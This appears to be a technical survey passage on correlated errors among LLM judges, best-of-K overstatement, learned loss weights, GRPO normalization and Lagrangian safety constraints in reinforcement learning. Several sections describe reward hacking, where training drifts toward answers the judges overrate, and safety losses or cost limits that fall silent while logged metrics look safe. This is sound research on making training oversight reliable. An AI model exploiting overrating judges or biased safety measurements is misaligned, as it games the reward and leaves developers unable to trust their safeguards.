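*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions that several models share. A model that makes two incompatible claims must be wrong about at least one of them, so the count gives a minimum for shared error without any labels. It misses shared mistakes that are consistent across questions, because these produce no contradictions. The paper also reports that the models' internal activations make shared error detectable under some conditions. Neither result conflicts with the proof, which concerns only scores.

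### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose a developer samples K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. The limit of √(2v log K) on the winner's expected overstatement, with v for the error variance of the average, leaves leniency aside and assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive number λ, the expected value of exp(λ × error) is then at most exp(λ²v/2). The exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials, so the expected largest error is at most

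(log K)/λ + λv/2.

This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound. The answers don't have to be independent of each other.

For the best of 100 answers, the bound on overstatement is 1.36 with five independent judges and 2.78 with five judges correlated at 0.8. The bound for a single judge is 3.03, so at that correlation the four extra judges barely improve the guarantee. Afrin and Shihab also show that the chosen answer's quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice the bound.

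Typical results are better than these limits. The next table gives the averages when true quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality has variance 1.

| Correlation between judges | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average quality lost | Expected disagreement on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1.55 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

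The last column is the same for the winner as for a randomly chosen answer. With normally distributed errors, the spread of the scores is independent of their average, so picking the highest average doesn't change the expected spread. At a correlation of 0.8, the winner is overrated by 1.55 points on average, but its scores typically disagree no more than those of a random answer. Discarding the answers with the most disagreement before choosing wouldn't reduce the shared error.

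Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero given everything observed earlier in the search. Training can violate that condition by moving the policy toward answers that the judges overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce such reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### How many judges a panel is worth

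The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.19. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99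 on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

On the main set, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. When at least one judge dissented, accuracy fell to 63.1%. A unanimous panel was therefore more likely to be right, but it was still wrong far too often for a developer to treat its verdicts as trusted data.

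Part of the correlation comes from ambiguous questions, on which anyone's label is more likely to differ from the majority. Even ten human labels drawn independently for each item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar ambiguity, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

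Using judges from different developers did little to help. Pairs from the same developer were only 0.05 more correlated than other pairs, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size, but it also found more agreement between more accurate models. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

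A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on similar questions. Averaging all 32 left 34% to 44% of a typical judge's error variance, while independent judges would leave about 3%. The choice of members mattered more than their number. Replacing at most two members in panels of the most accurate judges increased both the panels' accuracy and the diversity of their errors. Most of the judges removed were strong but redundant.

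Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare pairs of answers. The three models had an average accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, and together they were worth 1.41 votes. Five smaller open-weight models were worth 2.77 votes on the same pairs. A low effective number of votes means that averaging adds little, but the average can still be accurate. The majority of the three strong models was right 93% of the time, compared with only 70% for the majority of the five weaker ones.

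The effective number is also a poor guide to rare joint failures. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on half of all questions, and every pair has a correlation of zero. If the errors are fully independent, all three fail together on one question in eight. If the third judge is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, every pair still has a correlation of zero, but all three fail together on one question in four. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate. In a test of 67 language models on competition mathematics, all failed together on 5.2% of problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their correlations predicted roughly 2%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but a search for high scores is likely to exploit joint failures of this kind.

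### Measuring shared error with an imperfect reference

To measure shared error, a developer needs an outside reference, often a stronger judge or a human label. If the reference equals q + η, where η is its own error, then judge j's apparent error is e_j − η. The same −η enters every judge's apparent error, so noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, the apparent error variance of the judges' average score rises by τ², but their disagreement doesn't change.

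If five independent judges each have error variance 1 and the reference has τ² = 1, each judge's apparent error variance is 2, the apparent correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the five judges seem equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. Li and colleagues observed this effect with real labels. Their panel was equivalent to 4.24 independent people, on a measure of how diverse the judges' errors are, when the reference used all 100 human labels per item, but only 3.35 when it used five.

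The effect may also explain some of the correlation among the most accurate judges. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, but 5% of the labels in the answer key are wrong. Measured against that key, each judge appears to be 92% accurate, and the correlation between their errors appears to be 0.59. Those figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three newer models. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels for their ten open-weight judges, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. That result doesn't carry over to accurate judges, because wrong labels account for a much larger share of their apparent mistakes.

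Afrin and Shihab remove the false correlation with two references. Write ē for the error of the judges' average, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the references. The covariance between the two apparent errors is

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the last three terms are zero, only the true error variance remains. This requires each reference's error to average zero on each prompt and to be uncorrelated with the judges' errors and with the other reference's error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single reference gave estimates as high as 1.626, while two independent references gave estimates between 0.621 and 0.623.

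If the references share the judges' mistakes, the method underestimates the judges' error. Suppose the errors of five judges have a correlation of 0.8, and both references contain the judges' shared error c plus independent noise. The shared error then cancels, and the estimated variance is 0.04 when the true variance is 0.84. A second language model is therefore a poor choice of reference if it learned from similar data. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

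Suitable references are hard to find outside tasks with checkable answers. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models built on different base models, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss from choosing by the ensemble's score was 4.0 with one reference and 7.3 with the other.

### Tests of the theory

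Afrin and Shihab first simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers. No average exceeded its bound, and the quality lost never exceeded 12% of its limit. They made the simulated errors normally distributed, so the simulation checks the mathematics but does not show that real judges meet its assumptions.

Five reward models then scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. Averaging all five models did 2.8 percentage points better than using one model did on average, and it reduced overstatement more clearly than it improved the choices. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8% and the CARE method gave 9.2%, but these differences are within the noise. The model that wrote the answers was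 very weak, and only about 3% of its answers were correct, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

The final test was of a certificate, a procedure that turns measured errors into a guaranteed limit on overstatement. For each of m prompts it takes two answers, computes how much the judges' average exceeds each reference, and subtracts the result for one answer from the result for the other, which removes leniency. Half the average product of the two references' differences is the estimated error variance. The certificate adds an allowance for sampling error,

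C₁C₂ √(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences for the two references and δ is the accepted risk that the resulting limit on the variance is too low. It uses this upper limit in a version of the best-of-K bound that replaces the assumption about tails with a known range of scores.

With an exact answer checker as one reference and a reward model as the other, the median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance with 80 prompts was 0.61. In all 855 combinations that Afrin and Shihab tried, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

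## Experiments: loss weights learned from estimated noise

A network that learns several tasks at once has a separate loss for each, and these losses have to be weighted. A popular method estimates how noisy each task is and gives the noisier ones less weight. It doesn't need trusted data or a panel of judges. But it estimates the noise from the model's own errors, which also include errors caused by what the model has not learned yet.

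### Weights from task noise

Kendall and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for street scenes. From one camera image, their network labels every pixel by type (semantic segmentation), points from each pixel to the center of the object it belongs to, and estimates depth. They assume that the correct value y for a task follows a normal distribution around the network's output f, with a variance σ² that is the same for every image. Up to a constant, the log-probability of y is then

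−(y − f)² / (2σ²) − log σ.

Adding this up over the tasks and reversing the sign gives the quantity to minimize. For two tasks with squared errors L₁ and L₂, it is

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

Gradient descent adjusts the σs together with the network's parameters. Raising σ₁ lowers the weight on L₁ but increases the term log σ₁. Without the log terms, training could reduce the total by raising every σ without limit. For classification, Kendall and colleagues derive an approximate version with L/σ² in place of L/(2σ²).

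They tested the method on small versions of images from CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes.

| Training | Segmentation (overlap with the correct regions) | Object-center error, pixels | Depth error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Fixed weights from a search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Learned weights | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

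Learned weights did far better than equal weights but only slightly better than weights found by search. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the search was too coarse to find the best values, and that changing the weights during training also helps. At the end of training, their final model weighted segmentation, depth and object centers in the ratio 43 : 1 : 0.16, so segmentation had about 270 times the weight of object centers. Some of that difference only offsets the tasks' different units, since the learned noise depends on how each task's errors are measured.

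### Where the learned noise settles

For a fixed loss L, the best σ follows from setting the derivative of L/(2σ²) + log σ to zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L.

The learned noise variance therefore settles at the task's current loss, and the weight at 1/(2L). The classification version gives σ² = 2L and the same weight. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) does this calculation for several kinds of loss and concludes that the method amounts to dividing each loss by its own size. In practice σ lags behind the loss, but Kendall and colleagues found that different starting values converged within a few hundred training steps.

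Suppose a model has a main loss of 0.25 and a safety loss of 4, measured on examples of requests it should refuse.

- The main loss gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2.
- The safety loss gets a weight of 1/(2 × 4) = 0.125, one-sixteenth as much.
- Both weighted losses equal 0.5.

If the safety loss doubles to 8, its weight falls to 0.0625 and the weighted loss returns to 0.5. A developer who plots only weighted losses would see a flat line however much the safety loss changed. A multiplier that rises while the safety loss exceeds a limit would instead give that loss more weight.

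Substituting σ² = L back into the total leaves ½ log L for each task, plus a constant. Minimizing the sum of these logarithms is the same as minimizing the product of the losses. An update that cuts the main loss from 0.25 to 0.125 and raises the safety loss from 4 to 8 leaves that product unchanged. If the safety loss rose only to 7.9, the update would count as an improvement. With equal fixed weights, the same update would raise the total from 4.25 to 8.025, so training would avoid it.

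Gaps this wide between losses do occur in practice. *TRACE* (2026), which trains a model to read electrocardiograms, combines a reconstruction loss of 0.02 to 0.05 with a second loss of 4 to 8. It uses learned noise because a plain sum lets one task dominate. At those values, the weights would settle between 10 and 25 for the first loss and between 0.06 and 0.125 for the second. Neither is a safety loss, and evening out their scales is a reasonable aim. *Adaptive Self-Supervised Surface-Related Multiple Suppression* (2026), on removing echoes from seismic data, presents it as a benefit that the weighting automatically reduces the influence of a loss that grows out of proportion, but a safety loss should gain influence when that happens.

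### Noise and difficulty

The mean squared error on a task is the noise variance plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one. A safety loss of 4 could be all noise, in which case the correct weight under the likelihood is 0.125. It could also be 0.1 of noise and 3.9 of error that the model has yet to learn to avoid, in which case the correct weight is 5. The method assigns 0.125 in both cases because its formula uses only the total.

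The mistake can sustain itself because a low weight slows learning on the safety task, which keeps its loss high and its weight low. Meanwhile, the main task's weight grows as its loss falls. When the main loss reaches 0.01, its weight is 50, or 400 times that of the unchanged safety loss. The logarithmic term keeps the safety weight above zero but doesn't stop this ratio from growing.

Users of the method don't always distinguish noise from difficulty when they interpret the learned σ. *U-Fair* (2025), on detecting depression, describes σ as noise inherent in the task but also takes a higher σ to mean a more difficult task. In *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020) point out that an alternative, Dynamic Task Prioritization, instead gives difficult tasks more weight. They suggest that weighting by learned noise suits tasks with noisy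 labels, while prioritizing difficult tasks makes more sense when the labels are clean. Choosing between the methods therefore requires knowing how noisy the labels are, which can't be learned from the losses alone.

A reference model can help show whether a high loss comes from a hard example or from damage done by fine-tuning. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) subtracts the original model's loss on a safety example from the loss after fine-tuning. If the loss was 4 both before and after, the example was merely hard, but if it rose from 1 to 4, the model got worse on it. Using this difference as L in the noise formula wouldn't be enough, however, because the weight would still fall as the deterioration grew. The paper also proves that a model can stay within a limit on average deterioration and still get worse on a substantial fraction of safety prompts.

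### Equal relative progress

A defender of the method can reply that a small weight on a large loss adjusts for the loss's scale and doesn't neglect the task. Training minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so a 10% reduction counts the same for every task. In the example, a 10% reduction is 0.4 for the safety loss and 0.025 for the main loss, and with weights of 0.125 and 2, either one lowers the total by about 0.05. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that, with σ at its best value, multiplying a task's loss by any constant has no effect on training, so it doesn't matter whether a depth loss is in meters or centimeters.

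The argument is correct about units, but the same cancellation also removes priorities that a developer sets deliberately. If a developer multiplies the safety loss by 100 because safety matters more, σ² rises by a factor of 100 and cancels the multiplier within a few hundred steps. The multiplier has a lasting effect only if it applies to the whole safety term, including log σ, and the two versions would look much the same in a configuration file.

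Relative progress is also a poor measure when a loss can't reach zero. Suppose 3.6 of the safety loss of 4 is irreducible noise. Learning everything possible about safety would then lower the total by only ½ log(4/3.6) = 0.05. The main loss has no such floor, and reducing it from 0.25 to 0.0025 would lower the total by 2.3. The method compensates for multiplying a loss by a constant, but not for adding a constant to it. If every measurement of the main loss included an extra 3.75, the main weight would drop from 2 to 0.125, although no prediction had changed.

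Vandenhende and colleagues trained one network on five image tasks from the PASCAL dataset and compared it with separate networks for each task. Learned weights beat fixed weights found by search on three of the five tasks, but most of the gains came at the expense of one task, predicting surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces). The error on that task rose from 13.9 degrees with a separate network to 14.9 with fixed weights and 16.5 with learned ones. Vandenhende and colleagues attribute the higher error to the low weight that the method gives to tasks with high estimated noise. The labels for this task came from another model, so some of that noise may have been real.

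### Learned weights against fixed ones

Relative to separate networks, average performance over the five tasks fell by 4.60% with learned noise, 3.99% with equal weights and 2.86% with fixed weights from a search. On a second dataset of indoor scenes, with two tasks, performance fell by 0.23% with learned noise and rose by 0.41% with fixed weights. The best result there, a gain of 1.45%, came from GradNorm, another adaptive method, which evens out the size of the tasks' gradients and how fast each task is learned. But GradNorm wasn't reliably better either, since performance fell by 3.97% with it on the five-task dataset.

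Vandenhende and colleagues also found that multi-task training looks much better when the separate networks it is compared with are poorly tuned, which may have inflated some earlier results. Learned noise had the one clear advantage of working well over a wide range of training settings. In the indoor experiment, 40% of the best fifth of all models used it. A team that can do only a few training runs may therefore get better results with learned weights, even if a thorough search would find something better.

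Later work has mostly confirmed that fixed weights are hard to beat. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large comparisons in which they matched or outperformed more complex methods, and identifies the effort of finding them as the main open problem. It proposes finding good fixed weights within a single training run. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took fixed weights from the output of adaptive methods and got competitive results, which suggests that the benefit comes more from reaching a good ratio than from continually changing it. However, fixed weights could be less stable, as repeated runs with one set of them ranged from about −50% to −95% on the paper's summary measure.

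The 2024 work that derived the inverse-loss rule applies a softmax to the inverse losses to soften the rule. A softmax turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and a temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. In the running example, the inverse losses are 0.25 and 4. The safety loss gets 2% of the weight with T = 1 and 41% with T = 10. Someone has to choose T, so the adaptive method again depends on a fixed guess.

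No published experiment appears to have measured whether learned noise estimates reduce the weight on a safety loss. The danger follows from the formula and from results on ordinary tasks, such as predicting surface normals, but its size in a language model with a separate safety loss is unknown. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by fine-tuning the same model with fixed and with learned weights, then comparing the raw safety loss and the rate of harmful answers.

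The nearest evidence concerns weights that people set by hand. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to extract operational values from safety-critical messages. The standard loss weights every token, or piece of text, equally. When safety-critical tokens were given more weight, the model recovered 67.7% of headings, up from 20.8%. Performance on a critical detail can therefore depend heavily on its weight, but this result doesn't show how often learned noise estimates would produce a bad weight.

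### Weights for individual examples

A network can also estimate a separate noise variance σ²(x) for each input x. The loss for one example is then

½ log σ²(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The first term again penalizes a high estimated variance. The pull on the prediction is (f − y)/σ², whereas with ordinary squared error it is f − y. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that examples the network fits badly can therefore pull less than those it fits well. If the estimated variance matches the squared error, the pull has a size of 1 divided by the error. An example with an error of 0.4 then pulls with a strength of 2.5, and one with an error of 0.01 pulls with a strength of 100. With ordinary squared error, the first would pull 40 times as hard as the second.

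Their demonstration uses a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which a small network should fit easily. The failure unfolds in steps:

1. The network first finds roughly the best straight line and raises its variance estimate to match the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line cancel, so little pushes it away from this solution.
2. It begins to fit one part of the curve, and the estimated variance there shrinks.
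3. The well-fitted part gains weight, although most of what remains there is noise.
4. The rest of the curve looks noisy by comparison and contributes less and less.

After ten million updates the network still had not fitted the whole curve, whereas training with ordinary squared error reached the best fit in about a hundred thousand. The weighting had the same effect as reducing the probability of drawing points from the badly fitted region from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. The ensemble of Jiménez and colleagues, which wrongly treated a hard part of a curve as noise, failed for a related reason, but there regularization caused the poor fit.

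On a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when an agent pushes it, the method fitted the easy examples very accurately but fitted the hard ones poorly and assigned them high variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that these hard examples were the most important ones to get right, because they contained the physical interactions. A robot that learned from such a model would be least accurate about contact, and the model's high variance estimates would make those errors look like unavoidable noise.

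Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient with respect to the prediction becomes (f − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the original method, and at β = 1 the prediction is trained as it would be with ordinary squared error. At β = 0.5, if the variance estimates match the errors, this gradient has the same magnitude for every example.

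| Training loss | Sliding object, prediction error | Robot arm, prediction error | Depth from images, prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 0.00163 | 0.3854 |
| Modified (β = 0.5) | 0.0064 | 0.00096 | 0.3789 |
| Ordinary squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 | 0.3776 |

The modified loss removes most of the damage, but ordinary squared error, which weights every example equally, does about as well. On twelve standard regression datasets, squared error was always either the most accurate method or statistically tied with it. However, it doesn't estimate uncertainty, which is the real reason to learn a variance. Developers who want that estimate may not want it to steer training, and β lets them reduce its influence. Seitzer and colleagues don't recommend a single value of β for all tasks, because uncertain examples may be outliers in one task and important hard cases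 in another. They also advise against judging the model by the modified loss, since its value no longer reflects the model's quality.

### The spread of a few answers

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation s of their rewards, so a low estimated spread raises the weight. With k right answers out of G, a right answer gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and a wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). The next table shows groups of eight answers. Its last two columns, calculated from the identity that Bay and Yearick proved, give the size of the whole group's update in units of the contrast between right and wrong answers.

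| Right answers out of 8 | Spread s | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Update with division | Update without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight relative to the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says GRPO responds most strongly to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. That is true of the lone right or wrong answer in such a group, but not of the prompt as a whole. An evenly split group still produces an update about 1.5 times as large as a group with one right answer, though without the division it would be 2.3 times as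 large.

For large groups, Bay and Yearick give the extra weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's chance of solving the prompt. The weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. They applied this to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% received 13.9% of the total update without dividing by the spread and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, mainly because the attempts in a small group often all succeed or all fail on such problems.

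The small sample also distorts the estimated standard deviation. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, the true standard deviation is 0.22, but any group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer has a measured standard deviation of at least 0.33. A right answer therefore gets an advantage of at most 2.65, compared with 4.36 if it were computed from the true mean and standard deviation. This sampling error happens to partly offset the difficulty bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also proves that dividing by the standard deviation, which rescales the advantages, doesn't remove the bias that small groups cause.

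The extra weight on rare outcomes can help or hurt, depending on the verifier. If the policy can't solve a prompt and the verifier wrongly accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. On a safety prompt where seven answers are harmless and one is harmful, the harmful one gets −2.65, which usefully emphasizes a rare lapse. But a policy that lapses 1% of the time produces eight harmless answers in 92% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

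Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which drops the division by s. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which had made the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens than for one of 100. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics questions with both methods. Reasoning performance was similar, but answers grew less with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers became much shorter. Because they removed both divisions together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by s. The effect on length is what one would expect from removing the length division alone.

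Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of dividing by the spread, s, in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable chance of success. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This favors GRPO, but the simulation leaves out the main drawback. Each prompt had its own parameter, so extra weight on one took nothing from the others, whereas in a language model all prompts share the same parameters. Dividing by s also at least doubles every update, which by itself speeds up learning unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate.

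El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, find another drawback in a guarantee that each update improves the policy. The guarantee subtracts a penalty that grows with (1 − s)/s. This ratio is 1 for an evenly split prompt and 3.6 for one with a 5% success rate, so the guarantee becomes weak for the prompts to which the division adds the most weight. Bay and Yearick also don't favor one option overall. They think the choice depends on whether training should raise overall accuracy or put more emphasis on difficult prompts.

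### Adaptive data mixtures

Developers can also adjust how much training data comes from each source, such as books, code or web pages. Adaptive methods estimate how much each source reduces the loss and shift the mixture toward those that reduce it most. A source's share corresponds to a weight, and its estimated benefit to the error estimate.

*Aioli* (2024) compared such methods on language models with 160 million parameters, using six combinations of data sources. The baseline was stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source. Each existing method did worse than this baseline on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), despite using extra training runs to set its proportions. The paper attributes the failures to inaccurate estimates of how the mixture affects the loss.

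The paper's own method, also called Aioli, estimates these effects during the run, and its estimates were more consistently close to the optimal values. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, by 0.274 perplexity points on average and 0.439 at most. The possible gain from a good estimate was much smaller than the possible loss from a bad one. Adapting helped more when the alternative was an outdated estimate. When developers had learned the proportions in a shorter trial run, adjusting them throughout the final run improved perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by an average of 1.2 points.

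## Experiments: penalties and limits that tune themselves

Learned loss weights give a safety loss less influence as it grows. Other safeguards become stronger when a measured harm exceeds its limit and weaker when it doesn't. This approach responds better to growing harm, but the safeguard stays on only while the measurement shows a problem.

### A price for breaking a limit

Suppose a developer wants the highest reward J while keeping the average cost C, such as the share of trips with a collision, below a limit d. The standard method trains the policy to maximize

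J − λ(C − d),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". After each batch, the training code updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the estimated cost and K is a step size. The floor at zero is necessary because a negative price would reward the policy for causing harm.

Suppose the true cost is 0.12, the limit is 0.10, and the estimator reads 25% low, so it reports 0.09. With K = 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0.5:

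- With a correct estimate, the multiplier rises by 0.02 per update until the cost comes down.
- With the low estimate, it falls by 0.01 per update and reaches zero after 50 updates.

From then on the policy trains on reward alone, although its true cost is 20% above the limit. The logged cost is 0.09 and the multiplier is zero, as they would be for a policy that had learned to be safe.

This calculation holds the true cost at 0.12, but a real policy may take more risks as the multiplier falls. If its true cost passes 0.133, the estimate passes 0.10 and the multiplier starts to rise again. The rule therefore keeps the estimate at or below the limit, which allows the true cost to reach the limit divided by 0.75. A smaller K slows this process but doesn't change the final true cost. Random noise does less damage because it largely cancels over many updates.

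Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of underestimation in practice. They studied off-policy training, which reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy and uses a network to predict future costs. While the multiplier is positive, training pushes the policy toward actions with low predicted costs, so it tends to pick those whose costs the network underestimates. If ten actions each have a true cost of 0.12 and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest prediction averages about 0.09. When Wu and colleagues compared a standard method's predictions with actual costs over 100 test episodes, the predictions were far too low, and the policy often exceeded its limit.

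They also explain why errors in cost matter more than errors in reward. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, but the multiplier depends on comparing the estimated cost with a fixed limit. A small error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of that limit moves the multiplier in the wrong direction.

Their remedy replaces the predicted cost with an upper estimate, the average of several networks' predictions plus k times their standard deviation. This improved compliance with the limits. But the networks differ only in their starting weights, so they can easily share errors. If they all underestimate the cost by about 25% in the example above and k is 2, the standard deviation of their predictions must be at least 0.005 for the upper estimate to reach the limit, and at least 0.015 for it to reach the true cost. For policies that learn only from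 stored data, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead trains the cost network to keep its predictions for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen level. This doesn't rely on disagreement between networks, but someone has to identify which actions are unsafe or unfamiliar.

### Lag and oscillation

Even with a correct estimate, the multiplier reacts late because it is a running sum of past violations. With K = 0.01 and a cost 0.02 above the limit, it takes 5,000 updates to rise from 0 to 1. It later falls just as slowly, which can make the policy too cautious.

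Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied this delay with simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. In most of the environments, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated around it. The multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, so it peaked when the cost had already fallen back to the limit. A larger K made the swings smaller and faster, but at K = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

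They borrowed a solution from control engineering, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of excesses, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, which uses Δ, reacts immediately, and the derivative term, which uses ∂, acts before the cost reaches the limit. In one demanding task, adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, while rewards stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. In another task, the derivative term prevented overshoot.

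Later experiments were less favorable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several limits at once and got fairly stable results only in a narrow range of settings. A popular alternative, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the squared violation so it can respond before the sum builds up. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects this method to the first two terms of PID. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead estimates the disturbances that push costs up and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulations. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yu, Song and colleagues point out that the exact best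 response of an ordinary multiplier is all or nothing. Their smoother rule met its average-cost budget in all six test settings.

Faster control doesn't correct a biased estimate. In the worked example, Δ is −0.01, ∂ is zero and the running sum shrinks to zero, so a PID multiplier also falls to zero. The proportional term makes it reach zero sooner.

### Limits on an average

A policy can keep its average cost low and still fail badly in some episodes. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, PID training had an average cost of 13.72 per episode, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. A limit on the average cost allows these episodes if enough others have low costs.

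The same issue affects language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They wanted every answer to score below zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. They adjusted the multiplier using a moving average of the cost scores.

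Dai and colleagues' results support adapting the weight. They compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that human raters labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier accounts for only part of this drop, because they also retrained the reward and cost models each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model.

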